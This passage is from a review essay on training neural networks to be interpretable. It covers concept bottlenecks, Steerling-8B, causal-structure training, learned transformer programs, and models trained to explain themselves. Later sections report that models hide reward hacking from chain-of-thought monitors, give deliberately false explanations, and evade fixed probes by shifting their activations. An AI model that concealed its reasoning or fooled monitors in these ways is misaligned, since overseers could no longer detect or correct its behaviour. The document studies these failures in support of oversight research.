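The graded scores carried extra information about whether the other digits were odd or even. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy above this kind of ceiling, so a model that got 75% right here would have a leakage of 15 percentage points. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, because a person who replaces a score with the true label also removes the hidden information, which may make the answer worse.

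Training both parts together encourages leakage, because the task loss rewards any useful information in the scores. Developers can avoid this by training the second part on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use anything else. They can also round each score to yes or no before the second part receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses this remedy and a more general one, the information bottleneck, which pushes a representation to keep only what it needs to represent a concept. It also warns that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers to recover accuracy, may leak more than the original design.

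Other remedies depend on what researchers think causes the leakage. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one group thought the bottleneck was too small for everything the task needs, so they added unnamed concepts to hold the rest. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence each other and the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes a case for leaving leakage alone. If the concept list is incomplete, leaked information may be what makes the model useful. Leakage is still a problem for an inspector who relies on the names, because they no longer describe what the model uses.

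*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage more directly. It gives each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, so that the labels contain no information about the image, and then retrains the model. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should be right 10% of the time, and any accuracy above that is leakage. An existing method, the label-free concept bottleneck model, leaked strongly because its second part takes graded scores. The paper's new model, which represents how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

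### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, has applied this approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. It released the model in February 2026 and described it fully that August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

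No list of concepts existed for text of every kind, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, and software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, most of them topics. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts. To check whether the concepts made sense to people, the researchers showed annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators gave the machine-written names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

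The concepts enter after the last layer of the transformer. An ordinary language model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each possible token $y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the score of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the concept. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two miss. Because the last step is a multiplication, the token's score splits in the same way:

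$$h \cdot W_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

For the token "court", if the concept "law" has a score of 0.9 and $K_i \cdot W_y$ is 4, "law" contributes 3.6. If "tennis" has a score of 0.2 and its dot product is 3, it contributes 0.6. With 1.0 from the unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder, the total is 5.5. Setting the score of "law" to zero with everything else fixed lowers the total to 1.9.

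The exactness of this decomposition is little evidence of transparency by itself. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as what remains, the equation would hold even if the named concepts were meaningless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that a large remainder would make the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Training therefore has to make the model rely on the concepts. One loss matches the named concepts to the labels. Because the labels cover whole passages, this loss only requires a concept to appear somewhere in the passage. A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Training also drops part of the remainder at random, so that the model can't depend on it.

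To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first fed the true labels forward in place of the model's own concept scores. It cut this to half the time during the main training run and stopped feeding them forward in a shorter second stage, because the finished model has to work without labels. From then on, the loss for predicting text could push extra information into the scores. The four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracked don't include a leakage test like the one with shuffled labels.

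### How much passes through named concepts?

Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's output scores after the second stage of training, and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. They leave 12.4% and 10.7% for the remainder, but they don't show how much goes through concepts a person could look up. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. (The counts don't settle the split either, because a few concepts can contribute most of a score.)

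The measure also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution. The measure would still credit the concepts with

$$\frac{|5| + |-5|}{|5| + |-5| + |1|} \approx 91\%.$$

The evidence on whether the model needs the remainder is mixed. Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several standard tests. But when the company trained smaller models of about a billion parameters without a remainder, they performed worse, so it kept the remainder. These results could both be right, because the first covers a few tests on one finished model, while the second concerns what a model can learn without a remainder.

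Editing concepts gives more direct evidence that they affect the output. After the main training run, the researchers pushed the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. The concepts appeared more strongly in the text than when the researchers asked for them in a prompt, but the text was less fluent. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active however hard the researchers pushed. The second stage of training therefore rewarded the model for activating a concept when the researchers injected it, and for producing words typical of it. The combined score for concept and fluency rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about level with the 1.16 that prompting had reached earlier. This makes the model easier to control, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts mean the same thing in ordinary use, because training rewarded the response that the test measures.

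Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes a hands-on run of the model, but no systematic outside audit appears to be available. A LessWrong post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The author hadn't tested this, and the objection is too strong as stated because the concepts' contributions are terms in the output score. A version based on leakage is harder to answer, because the score for "law" may affect the output through information that has nothing to do with law.

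### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model at many sizes, with and without the module. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens in blocks. In both kinds, the module only slightly changed the rate at which extra computing power lowered the loss. The module's share of the parameters fell from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B, because the concept list stayed the same size while the rest of the network grew.

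The company also found that its four interpretability measures improved with computing power, and concluded that larger models become easier to understand. This conclusion is based on a narrower range than it suggests. The computing budgets for the small models with concepts ran from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 30, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of them. The fitted curve predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. But the measures didn't always improve as a single model trained for longer. The measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, rose late in the main run, fell to 1.55 in the second stage and rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

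The full-size model is compared with other teams' models, most of which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The figures are average scores in percent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
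| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10% below the average of the others, as Guide Labs says, and ahead of the two weakest. The instruction-trained version is about 26% below. All of these models are small by late 2026 standards, and they differ in training data as well as design, so the table can't show how much of the gap in scores is due to the concepts.

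### The layers beneath the concepts

The decomposition starts from the concept scores and doesn't explain how the model computes them. In Steerling-8B, an entire transformer computes the scores, and it is as hard to interpret as any other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states this explicitly and doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) traces concept scores back to the input with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token affects a score. This can show that the word "judge" raised the score for "law", but it doesn't show the steps in between. Two networks could add numbers with different algorithms, such as Clock and Pizza, and still pass identical scores to a concept layer at the end. If a model's lower layers checked for a secret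 trigger, the check would affect the concept scores only when the trigger appeared, and the model's list of concepts might not include one named after the trigger.

### Training on internal swaps

In interchange intervention training (Geiger et al., 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*), the developer starts with a causal model, which can be a short program with named intermediate variables, and assigns each variable to a place in the network, such as a group of neurons. Training then rewards the network for giving the right answers and for responding to changes at each place as the program would respond to changes in the corresponding variable.

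Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the program first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. Take a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 9).

1. Run the program on the source input, which gives $s = 9$.
2. Run the program on the base input but set $s$ to 9. The result is $9 + 3 = 12$.
3. Run the network on the source input and save the activations at the place assigned to $s$.
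4. Run the network on the base input, replace the activations at that place with the saved ones, and compare the output with 12.

If the output is still 6, the network doesn't use that place for the sum. If it is 15, the place holds $b + c$, since $14 + 1 = 15$. Both networks add correctly on ordinary inputs, so neither a loss on answers nor tree regularisation can distinguish them from the intended one. The swap does distinguish them, and because the whole procedure is differentiable, gradient descent can use the error to move $a + b$ to the right place.

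*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, states that the causal model is guaranteed to be a correct higher-level description of the network if the swap loss is zero. The loss has to be zero for every pair of inputs. Three single digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs, and a language model has far more pairs than anyone can test. A low loss on the swaps used in training is weaker evidence, which developers can strengthen by testing pairs they left out. Even the full guarantee covers only the chosen variables. In the example, it establishes where the network stores $a + b$ but not how it adds the two numbers.

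The other limit is that someone has to write the causal model and decide where its variables go, and different choices can give different results. The causal model needn't cover the whole task, however. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) specifies only how words break up into letters. Language models don't receive letters directly because their tokens are often whole words. For tasks such as reversing words and correcting spelling, the models learn the rest from data as usual. *pyvene* (2024), a software library, shows how to set up such training at one layer of GPT-2. Nobody has a causal model of everything a general language model does, so the method can impose selected mechanisms but can't make the whole model transparent.

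### Programs that come out as Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that whatever algorithm it learns in training can be converted into Python code. The network's layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, and each part of that list holds one named variable. An attention head either picks a position by a fixed rule and copies a value from it, or counts the positions that match a rule. The neuron layers work as lookup tables. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a program that a person wrote and turns it into a transformer's weights.

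Gradient descent can't choose directly between separate options, such as which variable a head should read, so training starts with a weighted mixture of the options and gradually shifts most of the weight to one of them. A converter then turns the trained model into code.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tested how useful that code is on nine small tasks. One program had to output how often each symbol occurs in a list, and got every test example right. A formal checker found that it answered six for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but seven wasn't among its possible answers because no training example had needed it. Another model of the same design failed on 42 inputs, all with a symbol that occurred six or seven times. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained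 five models, all five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs, which is a much stronger result than a good test score.

Other tasks were harder, such as listing symbols from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. It had counted the four 4s correctly. Its final step adds up contributions to each answer's score, as a concept bottleneck does. For the second position, this count lowered the score of the correct answer, 3, by 8.6 and the score of the wrong answer, 4, by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but not the whole program, which had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

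Converting a network into code can also greatly reduce its accuracy. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. On a variant of the counting task, all five models exceeded 99.8% accuracy during training, but four then lost accuracy as their choices sharpened. *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, a 2025 successor, proposed changes to training and attention. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented these changes for the frequency task, the average share of correct output tokens fell from 82% to 65%, though their version may differ from the original.

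The restricted operations mean that some simple algorithms need large programs. A hand-written program for adding numbers of up to $n$ digits needed $n + 2$ layers, and one for ranking symbols needed a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$, for lists of length $N$ with $V$ different symbols. Shorter programs may exist. Checking a learned program also quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For the variant of the counting task, the formal checker took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours on inputs of length eight.

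## Can a model be trained to describe its own computation?

A developer could reward a language model for explaining in words how it reached an answer. This requires no list of concepts, hand-written program or special architecture, but the explanation is hard to score. A model that adds numbers with the Pizza algorithm might describe the Clock algorithm instead, and checking that description against the model's answers would rarely expose the error. If the reward depends on how convincing people find an explanation, training will produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. To reward true ones, the developer needs separate evidence about the computation.

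### Scoring descriptions by experiment

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took this evidence from existing interpretability methods. They trained language models, which they call explainers, to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of input activates a given feature? A feature here is a direction in the target's activations. Its correct description, such as "city names", came from a public database of machine-written labels.
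- Would different activations change the output? The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed, for example from "France" to "Italy".
- Would removing part of the input change the answer? The input was a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: B", and the researchers ran the target with and without the hint.

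If $q$ is a question and $E^*$ is the answer from one of these procedures, the loss is

$$-\log p(E^* \mid q),$$

which is low when the explainer gives $E^*$ a high probability. It doesn't matter how plausible any other explanation would sound.

The target for the second and third questions was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of descriptions that were right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

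| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the examples so that removing the hint would change Qwen3's answer in about half of them. Without training, Qwen3 predicted a change in only 8.6%. A developer therefore can't just ask an ordinary model what influenced it.

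For features, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model compared each description with the database label and scored it out of 100. Llama's descriptions of its own features averaged 76.2, while copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. With only 0.8% of the labelled features for training, the Llama explainer reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

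The labels are only estimates. In a second test, a language model used each description to predict where the feature would activate. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 and the labels it learned from scored 43.3, so some of the explainer's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

### Why a model may explain itself better

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, because Qwen3 explained Qwen3 better than Llama did. The results for features suggest a more ordinary reason, which is that the explainer seems to need activations like the target's, and a closely related model also has these. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77.0, about the same as the target's own 76.2. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation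 from the target's activations to its own.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that privileged access follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own activations, while any other model has to learn to translate them, so the advantage isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This doesn't quite explain the result on the question about hints, where the gap between the two explainers was widest, because that question is plain text and neither explainer has to translate any activations. But Qwen3 can draw on its own tendency to answer such questions one way or the other, which also requires no introspection, while Llama has to learn how a different model answers.

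For checking a model, the accuracy of the description matters more than what the process is called. The tie with Llama-3-8B is useful because it means that the explainer can be a separate model, like the activation oracle in Szablewski and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained only the explainer, even when both started as the same model. Their method is closer to inspection transparency because it produces a tool for reading a finished model without making that model more readable.

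### Descriptions of a model that keeps changing

Training a model to explain itself may also change its behaviour, and explanations based on its old behaviour may then become false. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested how serious this problem is. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the input. In one task, the cue was a hint. In another, it determined whether a story about bad behaviour was told in the first or third person, since models tend to judge such behaviour more kindly when it is the user's. In the third, it gave the user's role, such as fiction writer, which can affect whether a model refuses a request.

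A second term in the loss penalised the model for moving away from its original answers, but its behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks, although all the training explanations described the original model. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the original model better than the new one.

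The researchers then replaced activations at many places in the network and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. In the model trained with the second term, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the explanation came to reuse the computation that produces the answer, but the researchers tested this only on the hint task. Guo and colleagues think this reuse happens only if the training explanations stay close to the model's current behaviour, but their tests of different learning rates gave some evidence that other factors matter too.

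### Rewarding written reasoning that matches a probe

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often doesn't match what the model computes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to reduce the mismatch. For each task, the researchers chose one strategy and checked separately whether the model's text described that strategy and whether a probe found it in the activations.

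The first task was answering two-step questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The strategy was to find the spouse first, and the probe tested whether the activations represented Justin Bieber. In the second task, a misleading hint followed the question, and the strategy was to rely on the hint. The third task was multiplying two-digit numbers. For 23 × 45, the written method gives 115 and 920, which add up to 1,035. If the researchers change 115 to 118 in the model's text, a model that is adding the two numbers will write 1,038, while one that recalls the answer will still write 1,035. The probe learned to predict which answer the model would write.

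Their metric is the average of two F1 scores, one for cases in which the probe finds the strategy and one for cases in which it doesn't. (An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms.) On two-step questions, Gemma 2's text and the probe both showed the strategy in 16.4% of cases and neither did in 29.3%. In the other 54.3%, the text named an intermediate person whom the probe didn't find. The score is

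$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 16.4}{2 \times 16.4 + 54.3} + \frac{2 \times 29.3}{2 \times 29.3 + 54.3}\right) \approx 0.448.$$

Averaging the two scores keeps a model from doing well by writing the same thing every time. Qwen3's text agreed with the probe in 81% of the hint cases, mostly because the hint had no effect and the text didn't mention it, but its average score was only 0.586. Before training, average scores across the three tasks and three models ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. When a hint did drive the answer, Llama and Gemma acknowledged it in less than 30% of cases.

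Hong and colleagues then trained the models to produce text that agrees with the probe. In the simplest of their three methods, they sampled several responses to each question, kept those in which text and probe agreed, and trained the model further on them. The other two methods also rewarded correct answers. Scores improved significantly in 25 of the 27 combinations of model, task and method. The largest gain was Gemma's on two-step questions, from 0.448 to 0.689. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points on the first two tasks, and it rose on multiplication.

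A model can earn this reward by changing its text, its computation, or its activations so that the probe is wrong. To check whether the probe was wrong, the researchers measured agreement again with a different tool for each task, which they hadn't used in training. Averaged over the 27 combinations, the score rose by about 0.08 on the probe and 0.06 on the second tool, so most of the gain doesn't seem specific to the probe. For the Gemma result, the score rose by 0.24 on the probe but only 0.07 on the second tool, so either the second tool is less sensitive there or part of the gain isn't real.

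The researchers used interventions to find out what had changed. In the multiplication examples that had become more faithful by the metric, altering the intermediate numbers changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards, so the models had started to use the method they wrote down. On the other two tasks, the interventions changed the output about as often before training as after it, so the models had mainly changed what they wrote.

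Both outcomes make the text more accurate, but an inspector learns different things from them. If training changed how the model multiplies, its explanation won't show how the original model did it. A developer may prefer the new computation anyway, and Li and colleagues suggest deliberately training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. On two-step questions, by contrast, Qwen3 mainly stopped claiming an intermediate step it hadn't used, which affected about 21% of examples. The metric counts these examples as faithful because neither the text nor the probe shows the strategy, but the text still doesn't explain how the model got its answer.

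### When explanations are deliberately false

The same kind of training can teach a model to give false explanations. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* to find out how much tools that examine a model's internals help when the model's own account is unreliable. They trained 720 models, all based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to answer yes or no by following a decision tree. Each input listed ten facts, and the tree used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each answer, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a reason from a different tree that used none of the same facts.

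For example, a model might agree to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A model trained to explain this falsely would say it agreed because the user lacked authorisation, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low. All 720 models followed their real trees on more than 95% of test inputs, so a model can learn both to do a task well and to explain it wrongly.

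An auditor, itself a language model, received ten inputs with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. A second language model applied the auditor's rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly when the auditor also received the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
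|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

(The researchers could still prompt the models in the middle column to give a reason, but these models had no training in doing so.)

True explanations were more useful than any internal tool. False ones did surprisingly little damage, and the drop from 75.0 to 73.1 is within the margin of error. The auditor could compare each explanation with ten real answers, which probably exposed many of the false ones. But its rules mentioned the irrelevant facts from the false explanations more often than they would by chance, so some still misled it.

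Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the answer. When explanations were missing or false, relevance patching and a simpler gradient method added about three to five points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, shows why. About 47% of the variation in its scores came from which fact was being scored, and only another 2% came from whether the model used that fact in its decision. For relevance patching, these figures were 3% and 56%.

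A simple program with no access to the model's internals predicted 78.5% of answers from the models with false explanations, almost as many as relevance patching, the best tool. The program took a vote among all the decision trees it could find that fitted the ten answers. It had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know, and relevance patching was better at identifying which facts mattered. *Pando* is also an easy test in one respect, because the models learned to give false reasons but not to hide their computation from the tools. If a model had learned to do both, internal tools might lose their advantage.

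### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Developers also read a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, usually by having another model read it. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o checked the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that doesn't accomplish the task. This can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Developers can also train the model with a penalty whenever the monitor catches it. *CoT Monitoring* found that a small amount of this optimisation produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but that such training can also leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to write reasoning that hides it from the monitor.

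Google has since seen a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

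Suppose that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In the earlier table of penalties, giving up a useful shortcut adds much more to the task loss than leaving out a few words, which adds almost nothing.

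In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from only one pair of runs and doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra hacking. The size of the effect may depend on the model. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and a model with less control might have been less able to leave the words out.

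Google cites this run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but developers can easily break that rule by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the reasoning changed.

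Hong and colleagues' reward also depends on what the model writes, but if the probe indicates that a hint led to the answer, a response that leaves out the hint gets a lower reward. Google's penalty did not compare what the model wrote with how it behaved, so the model always did better by staying silent.

### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that a model can learn to write reasoning that hides bad behaviour even if the monitor sees only its outputs. This can happen in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Second, each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Rewarding the output then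 reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

Some invented numbers show how the second effect builds up. Suppose a model openly discusses a shortcut in half of its attempts. The output looks clean in 60% of those attempts and in 90% of the others. If training keeps only the attempts with clean outputs, the share with silent reasoning is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%.$$

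If the model now writes silent reasoning 60% of the time, a second round raises this to about 69%, even though nobody has penalised any of the reasoning.

The researchers tested two mitigations, one for each effect. Compared with regular training, these improved the balance between how well a monitor could read the reasoning and how well the model did its task, without sacrificing either. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but a chain of thought that wasn't trained directly may still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

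### From single answers to an algorithm

Each correct description covers only the question that the explainer learned to answer. Correctly predicting how a hint changes the model's answer describes its behaviour, but doesn't show which algorithm it uses. Predicting the effect of replaced activations does depend on the model's internals, and Qwen3 did so correctly 64% of the time.

Describing a whole algorithm takes many such statements. If a description has five steps and each is right 64% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only

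$$0.64^5 \approx 11\%$$

of the time. At 83.4% per step, the figure is still only about 40%. Errors in real descriptions may cluster, which would leave more descriptions completely right, but nobody has trained a language model to give complete accounts of its algorithms and checked them step by step.

Developers can check a sample of descriptions by running the experiments. If they test 1,000 at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are false. In a set of a million, up to 3,000 could still be false, possibly including a description of the mechanism behind a rare trigger. Li and colleagues see trained descriptions as a fast complement to tools that examine a model's internals, and say that developers must always validate the descriptions with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

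## Does a reading of a model's internals survive being trained on?

Hong and colleagues rewarded models for text that agreed with a probe. A developer can also train a model until the probe gives the desired reading, for example until it no longer detects dishonesty. As in Hubinger's gold-coin example, this tests whether one reading is robust-to-training, but it doesn't make the whole model easier to understand. To tell whether the reading is robust, researchers have to measure the model's behaviour separately and check whether a new probe can still detect dishonesty.

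### Fixed and updated probes

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen did both in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), using three open models. They wanted to make two of them less harmful. Mistral 7B had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse from a version of Llama 3 8B, so both models complied with such requests. The third, Qwen3-14B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they wanted to make it more honest.

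In the simplest version, a probe gives each token a score $z = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and the probe learns $w$ and $b$. A positive score indicates harmfulness, or dishonesty in Qwen's case. The researchers fitted the harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from an existing dataset, and the dishonesty probes to labelled honest and deceptive responses.

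At each training step, the model wrote responses to 16 prompts and the probe scored every token. Each token contributed

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

to the loss. A token with $z = 0.5$, which the probe classes as harmful, contributes 1.5. A token with $z = -1.2$ contributes nothing, because $1 - 1.2$ is negative. If these were the only two tokens, the average would be 0.75. Once every token scores −1 or lower, this part of the loss is zero and the probe exerts no more pressure. The only other term penalised the model for drifting away from its original answers to ordinary requests.

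The researchers compared fixed probes with probes that they refitted after every change to the model. With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

The models had evaded the fixed probes by shifting all their activations in the same direction. Suppose harmful text scores 2 on average and harmless text −2, with the probe's boundary at 0. Subtracting 3 from every score gives −1 and −5. The probe now classes both as harmless, but the gap between them is still 4, and a new boundary at −3 would separate them as well as the old one did. Swapping two hidden numbers in a linear network likewise fools a tool only until someone refits it.

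Refitting the probe moves its boundary along with the activations, so shifting the activations lowers the loss only briefly. With updated probes, both models became much less harmful and kept at least 95% of their general ability, as measured on three standard tests. By then the updated probes had turned by up to about 90 degrees, so they could be reading a direction unrelated to the original one. Fitting a new probe after each step worked about as well as adjusting the old one.

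The researchers also tried sets of 16 probes, any one of which can flag a token as harmful. Training with a set of non-linear probes made Llama less harmful than training with a single linear probe did, at the same level of general ability, even though the two had been about equally accurate before training. So a probe's accuracy on a finished model is a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal.

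The honesty test used 100 prompts that press a model to contradict what it says when asked plainly. For example, Qwen normally agrees that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when a user demanded an article proving the opposite, it invented whistleblowers and suppressed records. After training, it challenged the premise. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best version of each model by its score on the same 100 prompts. With so few prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 0.09, so chance may explain part of the difference between the types of probe.

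Finally, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Model and property | Original model | Trained on one updated probe | Trained on 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
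| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Fresh probes did just as well on the models that had evaded a fixed probe, so a developer could have detected the evasion by fitting a new one. The results were similar on other datasets, where the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.91. However, probes were never very good on the prompts that showed the gain in honesty, where fresh probes scored 0.73 on the original Qwen and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained versions.

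### A recipe instead of a refusal

The less harmful models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Some responses steered towards a safe subject. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish, and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses, such as a program that called functions that don't exist, seemed to comply but contained nothing usable. Many became incoherent, especially Mistral's. Asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model wrote an introductory line and then the numbers from 1 to 61.

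The loss explains this, because it penalizes only text that the probe flags and provides no example of a good answer to a harmful request. Neither model already tended to refuse such requests, so training had no such tendency to strengthen. Qwen's honest answers stayed coherent and relevant, perhaps because it already answered honestly without pressure.

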